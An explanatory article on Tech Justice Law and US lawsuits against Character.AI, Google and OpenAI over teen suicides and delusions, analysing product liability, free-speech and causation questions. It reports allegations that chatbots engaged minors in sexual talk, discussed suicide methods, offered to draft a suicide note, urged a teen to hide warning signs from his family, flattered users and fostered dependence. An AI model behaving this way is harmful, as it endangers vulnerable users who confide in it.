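# Tech Justice Law Project and the lawsuits over chatbot harms

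## The organisation and the law it relies on

Tech Justice Law (TJL) is a US legal nonprofit that sues technology companies, chiefly the makers of AI chatbots, on behalf of people who say that a product harmed them or a relative. Meetali Jain, a human rights and civil rights lawyer, founded it in 2023 as Tech Justice Law Project. In autumn 2024 it filed what it describes as the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company, on behalf of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after becoming attached to a character on the app Character.AI. Many of TJL's later suits are against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more on one day in October. The cases rely mostly on law that American courts developed for power tools, cars and medicines, and much of the argument is over whether that law applies to software that holds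 conversations.

### People, money and partners

According to her biography in Tech Justice Law's *Meet Our Team*, Jain started out representing people detained on terrorism accusations after 9/11, some of them at Guantanamo Bay, and later worked at two law firms and taught constitutional and human rights law in the United States and South Africa. She began working on online disinformation in 2017 at the campaign group Avaaz, and moved in 2021 to Reset Tech, where she worked on US technology law and policy.

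In a podcast interview, the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *EVAP Ep 50 Meetali Jain* (2025), Jain described two frustrations from those years that explain a good deal about TJL. Her team had documented hate speech on Facebook in India and elsewhere and sent the company spreadsheets of it, but Facebook would remove perhaps a third. She concluded that chasing individual posts was a game of Whack-a-Mole and that advocates should go after the product's design instead. The other frustration was with legislatures. Industry lobbyists defeated most bills, and companies challenged those that passed in court on constitutional grounds, so she decided that accountability work was really happening in the courts.

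Jain at first planned to help private lawyers and state attorneys general who were already suing, rather than bring cases herself. She would find them experts and file amicus briefs, which are written arguments from someone who is not a party to the case. An early recruitment notice, Tech Justice Law Project's *Job Description*, lists four areas of work, none of which is running lawsuits: legal scholarship, a network of litigators (which includes matching prospective plaintiffs with willing litigators), a library of shared resources, and the training of young lawyers. Then, in May 2024, Garcia got in touch. Jain has recalled looking up what an AI chatbot was after they hung up. A youth organisation she contacted already knew, because its members' friends were using them.

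Since that call, about 250 people have approached TJL over harms they attribute to chatbots, Jain estimates in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026). Roughly 80% were men. The harms reported included self-harm, emotional dependency, lost sleep and delusions. Because these people were looking for a lawyer, the figure measures demand for TJL's help and is poor evidence of how common such harms are.

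The organisation is small for what it has taken on, with seven team members listed as of October 2026: Jain, managing director Sarah Kay Wiley, litigation counsel Tiffany Gillis Brown, a legal fellow who had graduated from law school that May, a legal assistant, an operations director and a communications consultant. Wiley came from a watchdog for the online advertising industry, and Gillis Brown from the US Department of Justice's civil rights division, where she co-led a working group on AI. Melanie Sloan, a senior adviser at the watchdog American Oversight, chairs the three-member board. The six outside advisers include the practising lawyers Carrie Goldberg and Linda Singer, the legal scholar Olivier Sylvain, and Ravi Iyer, who runs a technology research centre at the University of Southern California.

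There is much less information about TJL's funding. TJL started as a project of Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group with the tax status of a US charity, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Donate Now* still described it as that group's legal initiative in April 2025. Neither that page nor the recruitment notice names a donor or gives a budget. TJL now has its own directors, which may mean that it has become a separate body. In Tech Justice Law's *News*, a statement of 30 January 2026 uses the old name and one of 16 March uses the initials TJL, which roughly dates the change of name. The old name still appears in the website's footer and in some later headlines.

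TJL usually brings suits with private law firms as co-counsel. Its most frequent partner is the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm. Others include Edelson, McKool Smith and Susman Godfrey, and a Yale Law School project joined a suit in May 2026. TJL's own material is clearest about the nonprofit's contribution, which is experts, research, a network and contact with affected families. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Technology Design on Trial*, for example, describes a joint initiative with TJL that puts litigators in touch with technology researchers and legal scholars. The firms' contribution must partly be inferred. TJL's seven people could hardly run this many cases against companies of this size alone, and American plaintiffs' firms typically supply trial lawyers and advance the costs in return for a share of any recovery.

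Tech Justice Law also takes on cases that don't involve chatbots. In April 2026, according to its *Rampant, inexcusable harm*, it joined the firm Tycko & Zavareei in a class action (one suit on behalf of many people) accusing Meta of deceiving Facebook users in Washington, D.C. about scam advertising and knowingly profiting from it.

### What a plaintiff has to show

Jain told TIME she believes other lawyers had turned Garcia down because they assumed the company would get the case dismissed (*Meetali Jain*, 2026). A lawsuit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which is a list of allegations. The defendant can then ask the judge to dismiss some or all of the claims, through a motion to dismiss in federal court or a demurrer in California's state courts. The judge takes the alleged facts as true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. If they would, the case moves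 to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and make witnesses available for questioning under oath. A trial may follow, though most cases settle first, and a settlement doesn't determine who was right. When many similar suits are pending in California, one judge can handle them together in a coordinated proceeding.

The most familiar claim is negligence. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed in it, and caused the harm as a result. Whether a company failed in that duty depends on its conduct, including what it knew and what it tested, judged against what a reasonable company would have done.

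Under strict liability, a maker who puts a defective product on the market must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the maker was. California's Supreme Court adopted this rule for products in 1963, in a case about a home workshop tool that threw a piece of wood at its user's head. The usual justification is that the company can prevent the danger, or spread its cost over all buyers, far better than the injured person can. The plaintiff still has to prove a defect. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases generally claim a design defect, meaning that the product worked as built but the design itself was dangerous. They rarely claim that one copy of the product was made wrong.

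Courts have two main tests for whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Jurors can apply this test from everyday experience when, for example, a car's brakes fail on a dry road. It is less obvious what an ordinary person expects of a chatbot, since few people had used a modern one before late 2022. The risk-benefit test compares the design with a safer alternative. It considers how grave and how likely the danger was, whether the alternative was feasible, what it would have cost, and what it would have made worse. California allows a plaintiff to use either test. Under its risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Some other states make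 the plaintiff prove that a reasonable alternative existed.

Failure to warn is a separate claim. Even if a product's design is defensible, its maker can be liable for not telling users about a danger it knew or should have known about. Plaintiffs often plead all of these claims at once, because they need different evidence and a judge may reject one and keep another.

Each of these claims requires proof of causation, which may be the hardest part of a suicide case. The plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defect or carelessness or, in California, that the defect or carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the link between a defendant's conduct and the death. They made exceptions, such as when a hospital had taken charge of a patient,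 and these vary by state. A defendant can also argue that earlier illness, other people, or the user's own choices caused the harm.

If the injured person has died, relatives can bring a wrongful death claim for their own losses, such as lost support and companionship. They must still establish one of the theories above and show that the defendant's wrong caused the death. The estate can usually also pursue the claim that the dead person would have had, which lawyers call a survival claim.

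### Three ways to stop the claim

Strict liability applies only to products. For services, such as a lawyer's advice or a haircut, the injured person generally has to prove negligence. A product is traditionally a physical object sold to the public, and judges have long been reluctant to extend the term to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard the case of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to pick and eat. It held that the book's contents were not a product. The same court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because a pilot uses a chart much as he uses a compass, and it left open the possibility that software could be one too. A chatbot resembles the chart in some respects and the encyclopedia in others. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. In Garcia's case, a federal judge let product claims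 go forward in May 2025, treating the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design.

The First Amendment defence is broader because it can defeat negligence claims too. The US Constitution forbids the government to punish protected speech, and a court order to pay damages for speech counts as government action. The exceptions, such as incitement to imminent lawless action, are narrow. In 1988 a California appeals court threw out a suit by parents whose son had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is disputed, because no person chose the words. Companies answer that they designed the system that produces the words, and that users have their own right to receive information. TJL's *Protecting Our Freedom to Think* describes the group's litigation as resistance to giving AI products First Amendment rights.

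Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, protects online services from claims that would treat them as the publisher of content that somebody else supplied. A person defamed in a Facebook post can therefore sue the author but usually not Facebook. The statute fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model composes the reply. The defence is stronger where the system passes on text from another website, or where another user wrote the character. It has limits even for ordinary platforms. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snap over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a speeding car. Their claim concerned Snap's own design and did not depend on anyone's message.

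### One invented case, pleaded twice

Suppose a man talks to a companion chatbot every evening. One night he tells it that he is in danger of harming himself. It replies in its usual affectionate tone and asks about his day, and the conversation continues for two hours. He dies the next morning, and his mother sues.

In the first version of her complaint, she quotes the replies and alleges that they deepened his despair. This opens her claim to a First Amendment defence, because she is asking a jury to award damages for what the replies said, and affectionate small talk falls far short of incitement. The company will also argue that words are not a product, citing the mushroom book case as precedent. Section 230 probably does not protect the company unless another user supplied the text.

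In the second version she alleges that the company sold a product that could not recognise a plain statement of danger, pause the conversation and show a crisis line, and that it never warned users of this. She can now use both design tests. The first is whether an ordinary user would expect the app to carry on as if nothing had happened. The second is whether a pause was feasible and its benefits would exceed the harm from false alarms, including interruptions to novelists and to people who only wanted to talk. The Section 230 defence is even weaker here, because her claim concerns the company's own design. The First Amendment defence is weaker too, but the company will still argue that a safeguard which changes the chatbot's answers amounts to a rule about speech.

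That reply has some force, but how much depends on the safeguard. An age check or a limit on session length has little to do with what anyone says. A claim about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users, is much harder to separate from content, since flattery consists of words. The second version also leaves the mother facing the product question, with negligence as her fallback. It adds a causation problem too, because she has to show that a pause or a phone number would probably have made a difference.

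Jain prefers the second route and has said that intervening in design is the best strategy US law offers. She reads a recent Supreme Court case as a hint that some algorithms may not have full First Amendment protection. Juries may also be receptive to this approach. In March 2026, a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for their design choices. Tech Justice Law welcomed the verdict, though the case concerned social media platforms rather than chatbots.

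Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* states the principle more broadly, saying that conduct that would be illegal, exploitative or dangerous for a human being should not become immune because software carries it out. For some conduct the comparison is strong. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend towards suicide by phone and text message, and it rejected her free-speech defence. The invented case is less straightforward, because American law does not generally oblige a stranger to rescue anyone. A person who merely went on chatting that night might have broken no law. The principle stops a company from using the software as an excuse, but it does not by itself create a duty to act. To establish one, the mother needs product law or negligence, under which a company can owe its customers a degree of care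 that a stranger would not.

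## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the first ruling and the settlement

Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando in October 2024 over both what a chatbot had written to her son and how Character Technologies had designed the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of the case go forward. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any claims had been proved at trial.

### What Garcia alleged

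Conway gives the fullest neutral summary of Garcia's account in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). At that stage Conway had to assume the account was true, and no court has tested it since.

Character.AI lets users talk to "Characters", chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Users can create their own, though Garcia alleged that the company's programming and training data mostly determined how these behaved. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and up. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023. He talked to one Character that posed as a teacher and another that claimed to be a licensed therapist, but mostly to Characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one imitating Daenerys Targaryen. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual.

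Within a couple of months, according to the complaint, he was addicted. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a single day without the Daenerys Character. He spent more time alone in his room, left the basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app, and blamed social media. His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. He found it five days later and exchanged a few last messages with the Character, which asked him to "come home" to her. He died by suicide soon afterwards. (Conway's order misprints the year as 2025.)

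The *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) named Character Technologies, which makes the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google; and Google's parent, Alphabet. Garcia later agreed to drop Alphabet. TJL and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought the case, with Jain as co-counsel. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* lists claims of wrongful death, strict liability for a defective design and for failure to warn, negligence, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The suit also claimed negligence per se, or negligence shown by the breach of a statute.

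### A product, but only in part

In January 2025, Character Technologies asked Conway to dismiss the entire case. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, identifies the company's main arguments. The company argued that the First Amendment bars liability for expressive content and that a win for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive that content. It also argued that product liability does not cover services or intangible ideas. Section 230 plays no part in Conway's order.

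Florida's strict liability rule does not define "product". Conway acknowledged that courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and that they had split over whether social media platforms are products. She drew on a Florida trial court's decision in a case where a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it conveyed.

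Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaint. Some allegations were about content, such as the sexual conversations and the Characters' remarks about suicide. Others were about the app's design. Garcia alleged that it did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent material, and made its Characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

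That line was easier to draw for Lyft. A driver who looks at a screen may crash whatever the screen shows, whereas the harm Garcia alleged came through conversation. Conway answered that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This works well for age checks, because the conversations would not have happened, whatever they contained, if the company had kept younger teenagers out. It works less well for the human mannerisms, because an "Uhm" from a Character is both a design choice and text. Conway did not sort the allegations any further, and at that stage she did not need to. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts think chatbots' humanlike manner, long conversations and memory for personal details encourage emotional bonds. That supports the general theory, but it is not evidence of what caused the boy's death.

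Garcia's negligence claim also survived. She argued that the defendants had a special relationship with Sewell, but Conway found no authority for that, since Florida law reserves this kind of duty for those who take a person into custody or control, as a hospital does. Garcia also argued that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk of harm. Florida imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general, foreseeable risk and who is in a position to control it. On the facts alleged, releasing Character.AI was such an activity, so this rule is one possible source of a chatbot company's duty to act.

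Conway allowed most of the other claims to proceed with less discussion. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of the dangers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who blogs about internet law, asked whether a mother who did not use the app would ever have seen a warning (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). A parent seems the natural person to warn about a product that children use, but Garcia would eventually have had to show how a warning would have reached her.

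Conway dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically expect offensive physical contact before they call conduct outrageous enough, and Sewell interacted with the Characters only through a device. Even if the conduct had been outrageous, it was directed at Sewell, and Garcia was not present when it happened.

### Google and the founders

As engineers at Google, Shazeer and De Freitas developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. According to the complaint, they wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies. Google later supplied the startup with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it licensed the startup's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men. Google argued that it was only an investor and supplier and had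 not made or distributed Character.AI.

Conway allowed two theories against Google. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. Conway wrote that Character Technologies' use of technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public would not have been enough. But Garcia also alleged, among other things, that Google had contributed intellectual property and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips.

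The other theory, aiding and abetting, requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. Conway relied on allegations that Google's own employees had researched the dangers of its models to show knowledge, and on services that Google had tailored to Character Technologies' needs to show help. She contrasted these services with Twitter accounts, which ISIS could use like anyone else. The Supreme Court had found in 2023 that providing those accounts was insufficient.

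Goldman worried that any company that lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for whatever they build. Conway's remark about public technology limits that danger, but a supplier whose model is defective would still risk liability, even if it didn't help build the finished app. Goldman's point about knowledge is stronger, because the warnings by Google's staff concerned an earlier model, and Google or Character Technologies may have dealt with the problem before Sewell opened the app. Evidence could have shown whether they did, but the case ended before a court weighed any.

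The founders were less certain to remain defendants than the headlines suggested. Garcia conceded that neither had enough connection with Florida to give a court there authority over him on the usual grounds. She argued instead that the two had dominated the company so completely that it was their alter ego. Conway thought Garcia's allegations might conceivably support that theory, so she gave her 90 days to look for evidence and allowed the founders to raise the objection again afterwards. MLex's *Character.AI co-founders argue they don't belong in Florida lawsuit over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that both did so in August. Garcia was still opposing Shazeer's or De Freitas's exit from the case in December, and Law360's timeline of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, shows no ruling on it before the settlement.

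### Whether the output is speech

The defendants' First Amendment argument was mainly that users have a right to receive what the Characters write. They did not rely on their own right to speak, and nobody claimed that the chatbot had rights. Calvert had noted before the ruling that this argument is attractive because a court need not decide who is speaking. Garcia replied that a company cannot assert its customers' rights. Conway disagreed, comparing Character Technologies to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer.

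But a right to receive speech helps the defendants only if the output is speech. They compared the Characters to the characters in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected since 2011, and to people on social media. Conway answered that they had not explained what made the cases alike, or "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot). She looked to a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about how platforms moderate content. Barrett reasoned that when a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out a human choice about expression. She asked, but did not answer, whether a human has made such a choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to determine which posts those are.

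Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like Barrett's AI tool, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage". So the defence failed for the time being, but the defendants could have raised it again at summary judgment, when a judge rules on the evidence before a trial.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) claims more than Conway decided. It says the model's output is not protected speech because it lacks the human intention that expression requires. Conway did not hold that the output is unprotected or that it lacks this intention. She left the question open and accepted the defendants' point that Garcia's proposed intent requirement belongs to a test for conduct, such as flag burning, though she went on to reason that speech, too, must be expressive. Tech Justice Law's current case page is slightly more qualified,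 since it mentions the early stage of the case, but it still attributes to her a conclusion about human intent.

The statement went too far in two other places. TJL wrote that the language model is a product, but Conway had said this only of the app, and only for claims about its design. TJL also wrote that the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction, which she had put off deciding. It described the ruling on Google accurately, saying only that Garcia had "sufficiently alleged" Google's involvement and knowledge. Lawyers tend to describe a win generously on the day, but the order contains no holding that chatbot output is not speech.

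### The critics

Some of TJL's opponents read the order just as broadly. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, warned in a heading of its brief about "holding that LLM output is not speech". Its main argument, though, does not depend on that reading. FIRE (2025) argued that arranging words into intelligible messages is speech whatever tool is used, and that people make choices throughout the process, because developers select and reward certain kinds of text and users steer the conversation.

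The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), which took no view on who should win, described those choices in more detail. Workers label training data and grade draft answers against a standard the company sets, and developers write rules about what the model should avoid. The groups compared this with ELIZA, an early chatbot for which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a rule to answer the words "my mother" by asking about other family members.

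The comparison also shows where the argument is weakest. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules himself. Training a modern model shapes its tendencies, so a company can intend a warm tone without intending, or even foreseeing, any particular sentence. It is a real question whether such a sentence is the company's expression, but the defendants had barely raised it with Conway. FIRE acknowledged in a footnote that the defendants had raised only the rights of users. That may have been deliberate. Goldman noted that a company relying on listeners' rights can avoid saying that it publishes the output, which helps if someone later sues it for defamation.

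FIRE also asked whether, if AI output had no protection at all, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise officials or make them leave the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, out of a student's history project. It also asked how chatbot output could defame anyone if it is not speech. These are good reasons not to hold that AI output is never speech. They are weaker reasons for dismissing Garcia's case, since people pay damages for defamation even though it is speech. A court could accept that the Characters' output was speech and still allow a claim about missing age checks.

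Calvert made a narrower objection in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). He noted that Barrett had been writing about a platform's editorial choices over other people's posts, whereas Conway had framed the case around users' right to receive new text. Calvert thought the video game decision already covered the Characters because they communicate ideas through dialogue and interaction. The best reply is that somebody must speak before anyone can have a right to listen, so Barrett's question about human choice is still relevant. That reply is not conclusive. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without first asking whether its foreign senders had constitutional rights, although people had written that propaganda, unlike a chatbot's output.

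Goldman disputed the distinction on which the product ruling depends. He argued that design is part of a developer's expression, and that nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does. A federal judge in Illinois had taken a similar view in April 2025, when he rejected claims that the game Roblox was addictive. In a passage quoted in FIRE's brief, the judge said that a rule against ending chapters on cliffhangers would also leave a book's content unchanged, but would plainly still be a rule about speech. The comparison is persuasive for features that work through what a chatbot writes, but much less so for a missing report button. Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025 when it upheld a Texas law requiring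 age checks on pornographic websites, although the decision concerned sexual material and not chatbots in general.

### No appeal, then a settlement

A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court must usually wait until the case is over to appeal. Character Technologies and Google asked for permission to appeal early, and FIRE and the two digital rights groups wrote briefs supporting that request. Conway rejected all four outside briefs as unhelpful, according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). In July she denied the request. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) gives her reasons: the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that court would have to work through the factual allegations to review the ruling. FIRE, however, had argued that a ruling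 for the companies might end the case entirely.

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had settled, and the court closed the case. Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that the agreement covered the company, both founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The parties did not disclose the terms.

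JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the parties had settled in principle and had 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case. The court gave them more time in April, according to a footnote in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026). In that order, issued on 11 June, the court threw out an Orlando law firm's claim to part of the legal fees because the firm's own records contradicted it. The court did not mention any final judgment.

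Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It is looking for a buyer in a court-supervised sale, according to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company blaming high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", so the lawsuits were at most one cause among several. It is unclear whether the settlement was complete by then. If the company still owed Sewell's parents money, they would probably have to claim it alongside its other creditors. The bankruptcy would not release Google from anything it had agreed to pay.

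### Why the order binds no other court

A federal trial judge's ruling binds the parties in the case, but other judges, even in the same courthouse, may disagree with it, and she can change it herself until final judgment. The fight over an early appeal mattered because a First Amendment ruling from the appeals court in Atlanta would have bound the federal trial courts of Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Florida's Supreme Court has final authority on whether an app is a product under Florida law, and other states can define products differently. The settlement is a contract to stop litigating and did not strengthen the order. No judge or jury found that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

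Other judges can still find Conway's reasoning persuasive, though they can also look to other rulings. Conway herself drew on two sources that did not bind her, the Lyft decision and a recommendation about the dating app Grindr that no judge had adopted. Two days before her order came out, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasted the two rulings because the Georgia one suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech.

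There is little evidence that later courts have followed Conway. Tech Justice Law calls her holdings important on its case page, but cites no later ruling that adopts them, though one would expect to find such rulings there. Goldman predicted that the order would encourage plaintiffs' lawyers to bring more cases regardless of what happened on appeal. Tech Justice Law's next big cases, against OpenAI, were in California state court, where judges did not have to follow Conway's order.

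## The suits against OpenAI: Raine and the coordinated cases

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. TJL helped write the complaint, its first against OpenAI. By December 2026 one judge was handling 33 lawsuits over harm attributed to ChatGPT, and he had apparently not yet ruled on whether product liability applies to the chatbot.

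### What the Raines allege

The parents' account in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) draws heavily on Adam's chats. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by the end of that year he was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. Over the following months, they allege, it discussed methods with him, presented itself as the one confidant who really knew him, and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted someone to notice and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the signs from his family. He died on 11 April 2025. According to the complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

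The Raines blame five features of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024: a memory that stored personal details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and availability at any hour. They say OpenAI chose this combination to make users dependent. Constant availability alone would be a weak complaint, since crisis lines are also open all night. The parents claim strict liability and negligence, each for both the design and the failure to warn, along with unfair business practices, wrongful death and a survival claim. They want damages and court-ordered safeguards.

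The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* keeps the same seven claims but makes the accusation more specific. The Raines now allege that, under OpenAI's original rule, ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

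If OpenAI once used a refusal rule, that is good evidence that a safer design was feasible. The allegation also concerns instructions that people at OpenAI wrote down, which should be easier to prove than a flaw inside a language model. The rise in Adam's use is weaker evidence, because a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more anyway. OpenAI can also argue that refusals do harm, since a person who confides in a chatbot and is refused may not seek help from anyone else.

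TJL had left the case by then. The original complaint lists both TJL and the law firm Edelson as counsel, but the amended one lists only Edelson. TJL described its role in a November 2025 petition, now attached to the San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). It wrote that it began investigating in summer 2025, teamed up with Edelson, and was involved in "all aspects of the preparation and filing" of the original complaint, but was "no longer counsel". The petition gives no reason for the change. TJL can therefore take some credit for starting the case, but the allegations about the refusal rule appear only in Edelson's amended complaint.

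### OpenAI's answer, and the problem of causation

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It said he had told the chatbot that, for several years before using it, he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts. He had also written that he reached out to people around him and they ignored him. OpenAI concluded that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

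OpenAI also said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted Adam Raine's chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December, it said the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

The 100 referrals do not settle the case. The Raines had already conceded that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to its replies, and they object to everything else in those replies. The referrals may even help the parents, because they suggest that ChatGPT had detected a crisis, and the parents can ask why the conversation then continued. A jury would need to know when the referrals came and what followed each one.

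Adam's earlier risk factors are a more serious problem for the claim. Under California's substantial-factor test, ChatGPT does not have to have been the only cause of his death, and a company can be liable for harming someone who was already fragile. But the claim fails if he would have died anyway. The transcripts are an unusually full record of what a person read in the months before a suicide, but they can't show what he would have done without ChatGPT, so each side will probably need psychiatric experts on that question.

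The families also face the old rule that suicide is an independent act, which breaks the chain of causation. A California appeals court held in 1960 that a careless defendant is liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the person could still understand and control the act. This may be one reason TJL's petition attributes every death in the group, including Adam's, partly to an "AI-related delusional disorder". The families also argue that suicide cannot break the chain when it is the danger the missing safeguards were meant to prevent. That seems to be the better argument for Adam, since his parents mostly describe growing despair.

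OpenAI also blames Adam's own conduct. According to TechSpot, the company claimed that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm, and argued that he broke terms of service forbidding users to seek advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI programmed it to act. In California, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, though a user's fault can reduce the damages. It seems hard for OpenAI to call these conversations unforeseeable if it wrote instructions for handling them, as the Raines allege.

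### Seven suits on one day

On 6 November 2025, TJL and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more cases in California state courts, one of them with the Lanier Law Firm. Four concern deaths and three concern psychological injuries. Only one, Lacey, involves a minor.

| Case | Person harmed | Age | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamblin | Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death by suicide |
| Lacey | Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death by suicide |
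| Enneking | Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the petition gives both) | Death by suicide |
| Fox | Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death by suicide |
| Madden | Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Irwin | Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Brooks | Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions |

Tech Justice Law says the harms survivors suffered included involuntary commitment, damaged professional reputations and debt. The survivors' cases avoid the rule that treats suicide as an independent act, and these plaintiffs can testify about what they believed and when. But OpenAI can argue that the illness came first and that a person with delusions will bring them to anything they use, including a chatbot.

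The four death cases include a claim that the original Raine complaint did not list separately. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide, and the families argue that breaking this law is itself negligence. Shamblin's parents also cite the manslaughter statute. Intent will be difficult to prove, because the encouragement came from a model and the families need to show that OpenAI or the people who run it acted deliberately.

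All seven cases, like Raine, concern GPT-4o. OpenAI gave the sycophancy allegation some support when it withdrew an update to the model in late April 2025 for flattering users too much. Adam had died two weeks before, so that update cannot explain his case.

### One judge for 33 cases

TJL and the Social Media Victims Law Center then asked for one judge to handle their seven suits and Raine together. They expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees and 15 experts, and wanted to avoid repeating this in eight separate cases or getting contradictory rulings. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines, who were TJL's former clients, opposed it, as did First County Bank, which had sued for the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son. The order does not record the Raines' reasons, but they had the oldest case and the most to lose from waiting for the others.

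Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request on 30 January 2026 and granted it on 3 February, placing twelve cases in the coordinated proceeding JCCP 5431, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". He halted them until a permanent judge was in place, and nobody could challenge the complaints in the meantime. The coordinated cases remain separate, so the judge can decide common legal questions once, but each plaintiff still has to prove what ChatGPT did to a particular person.

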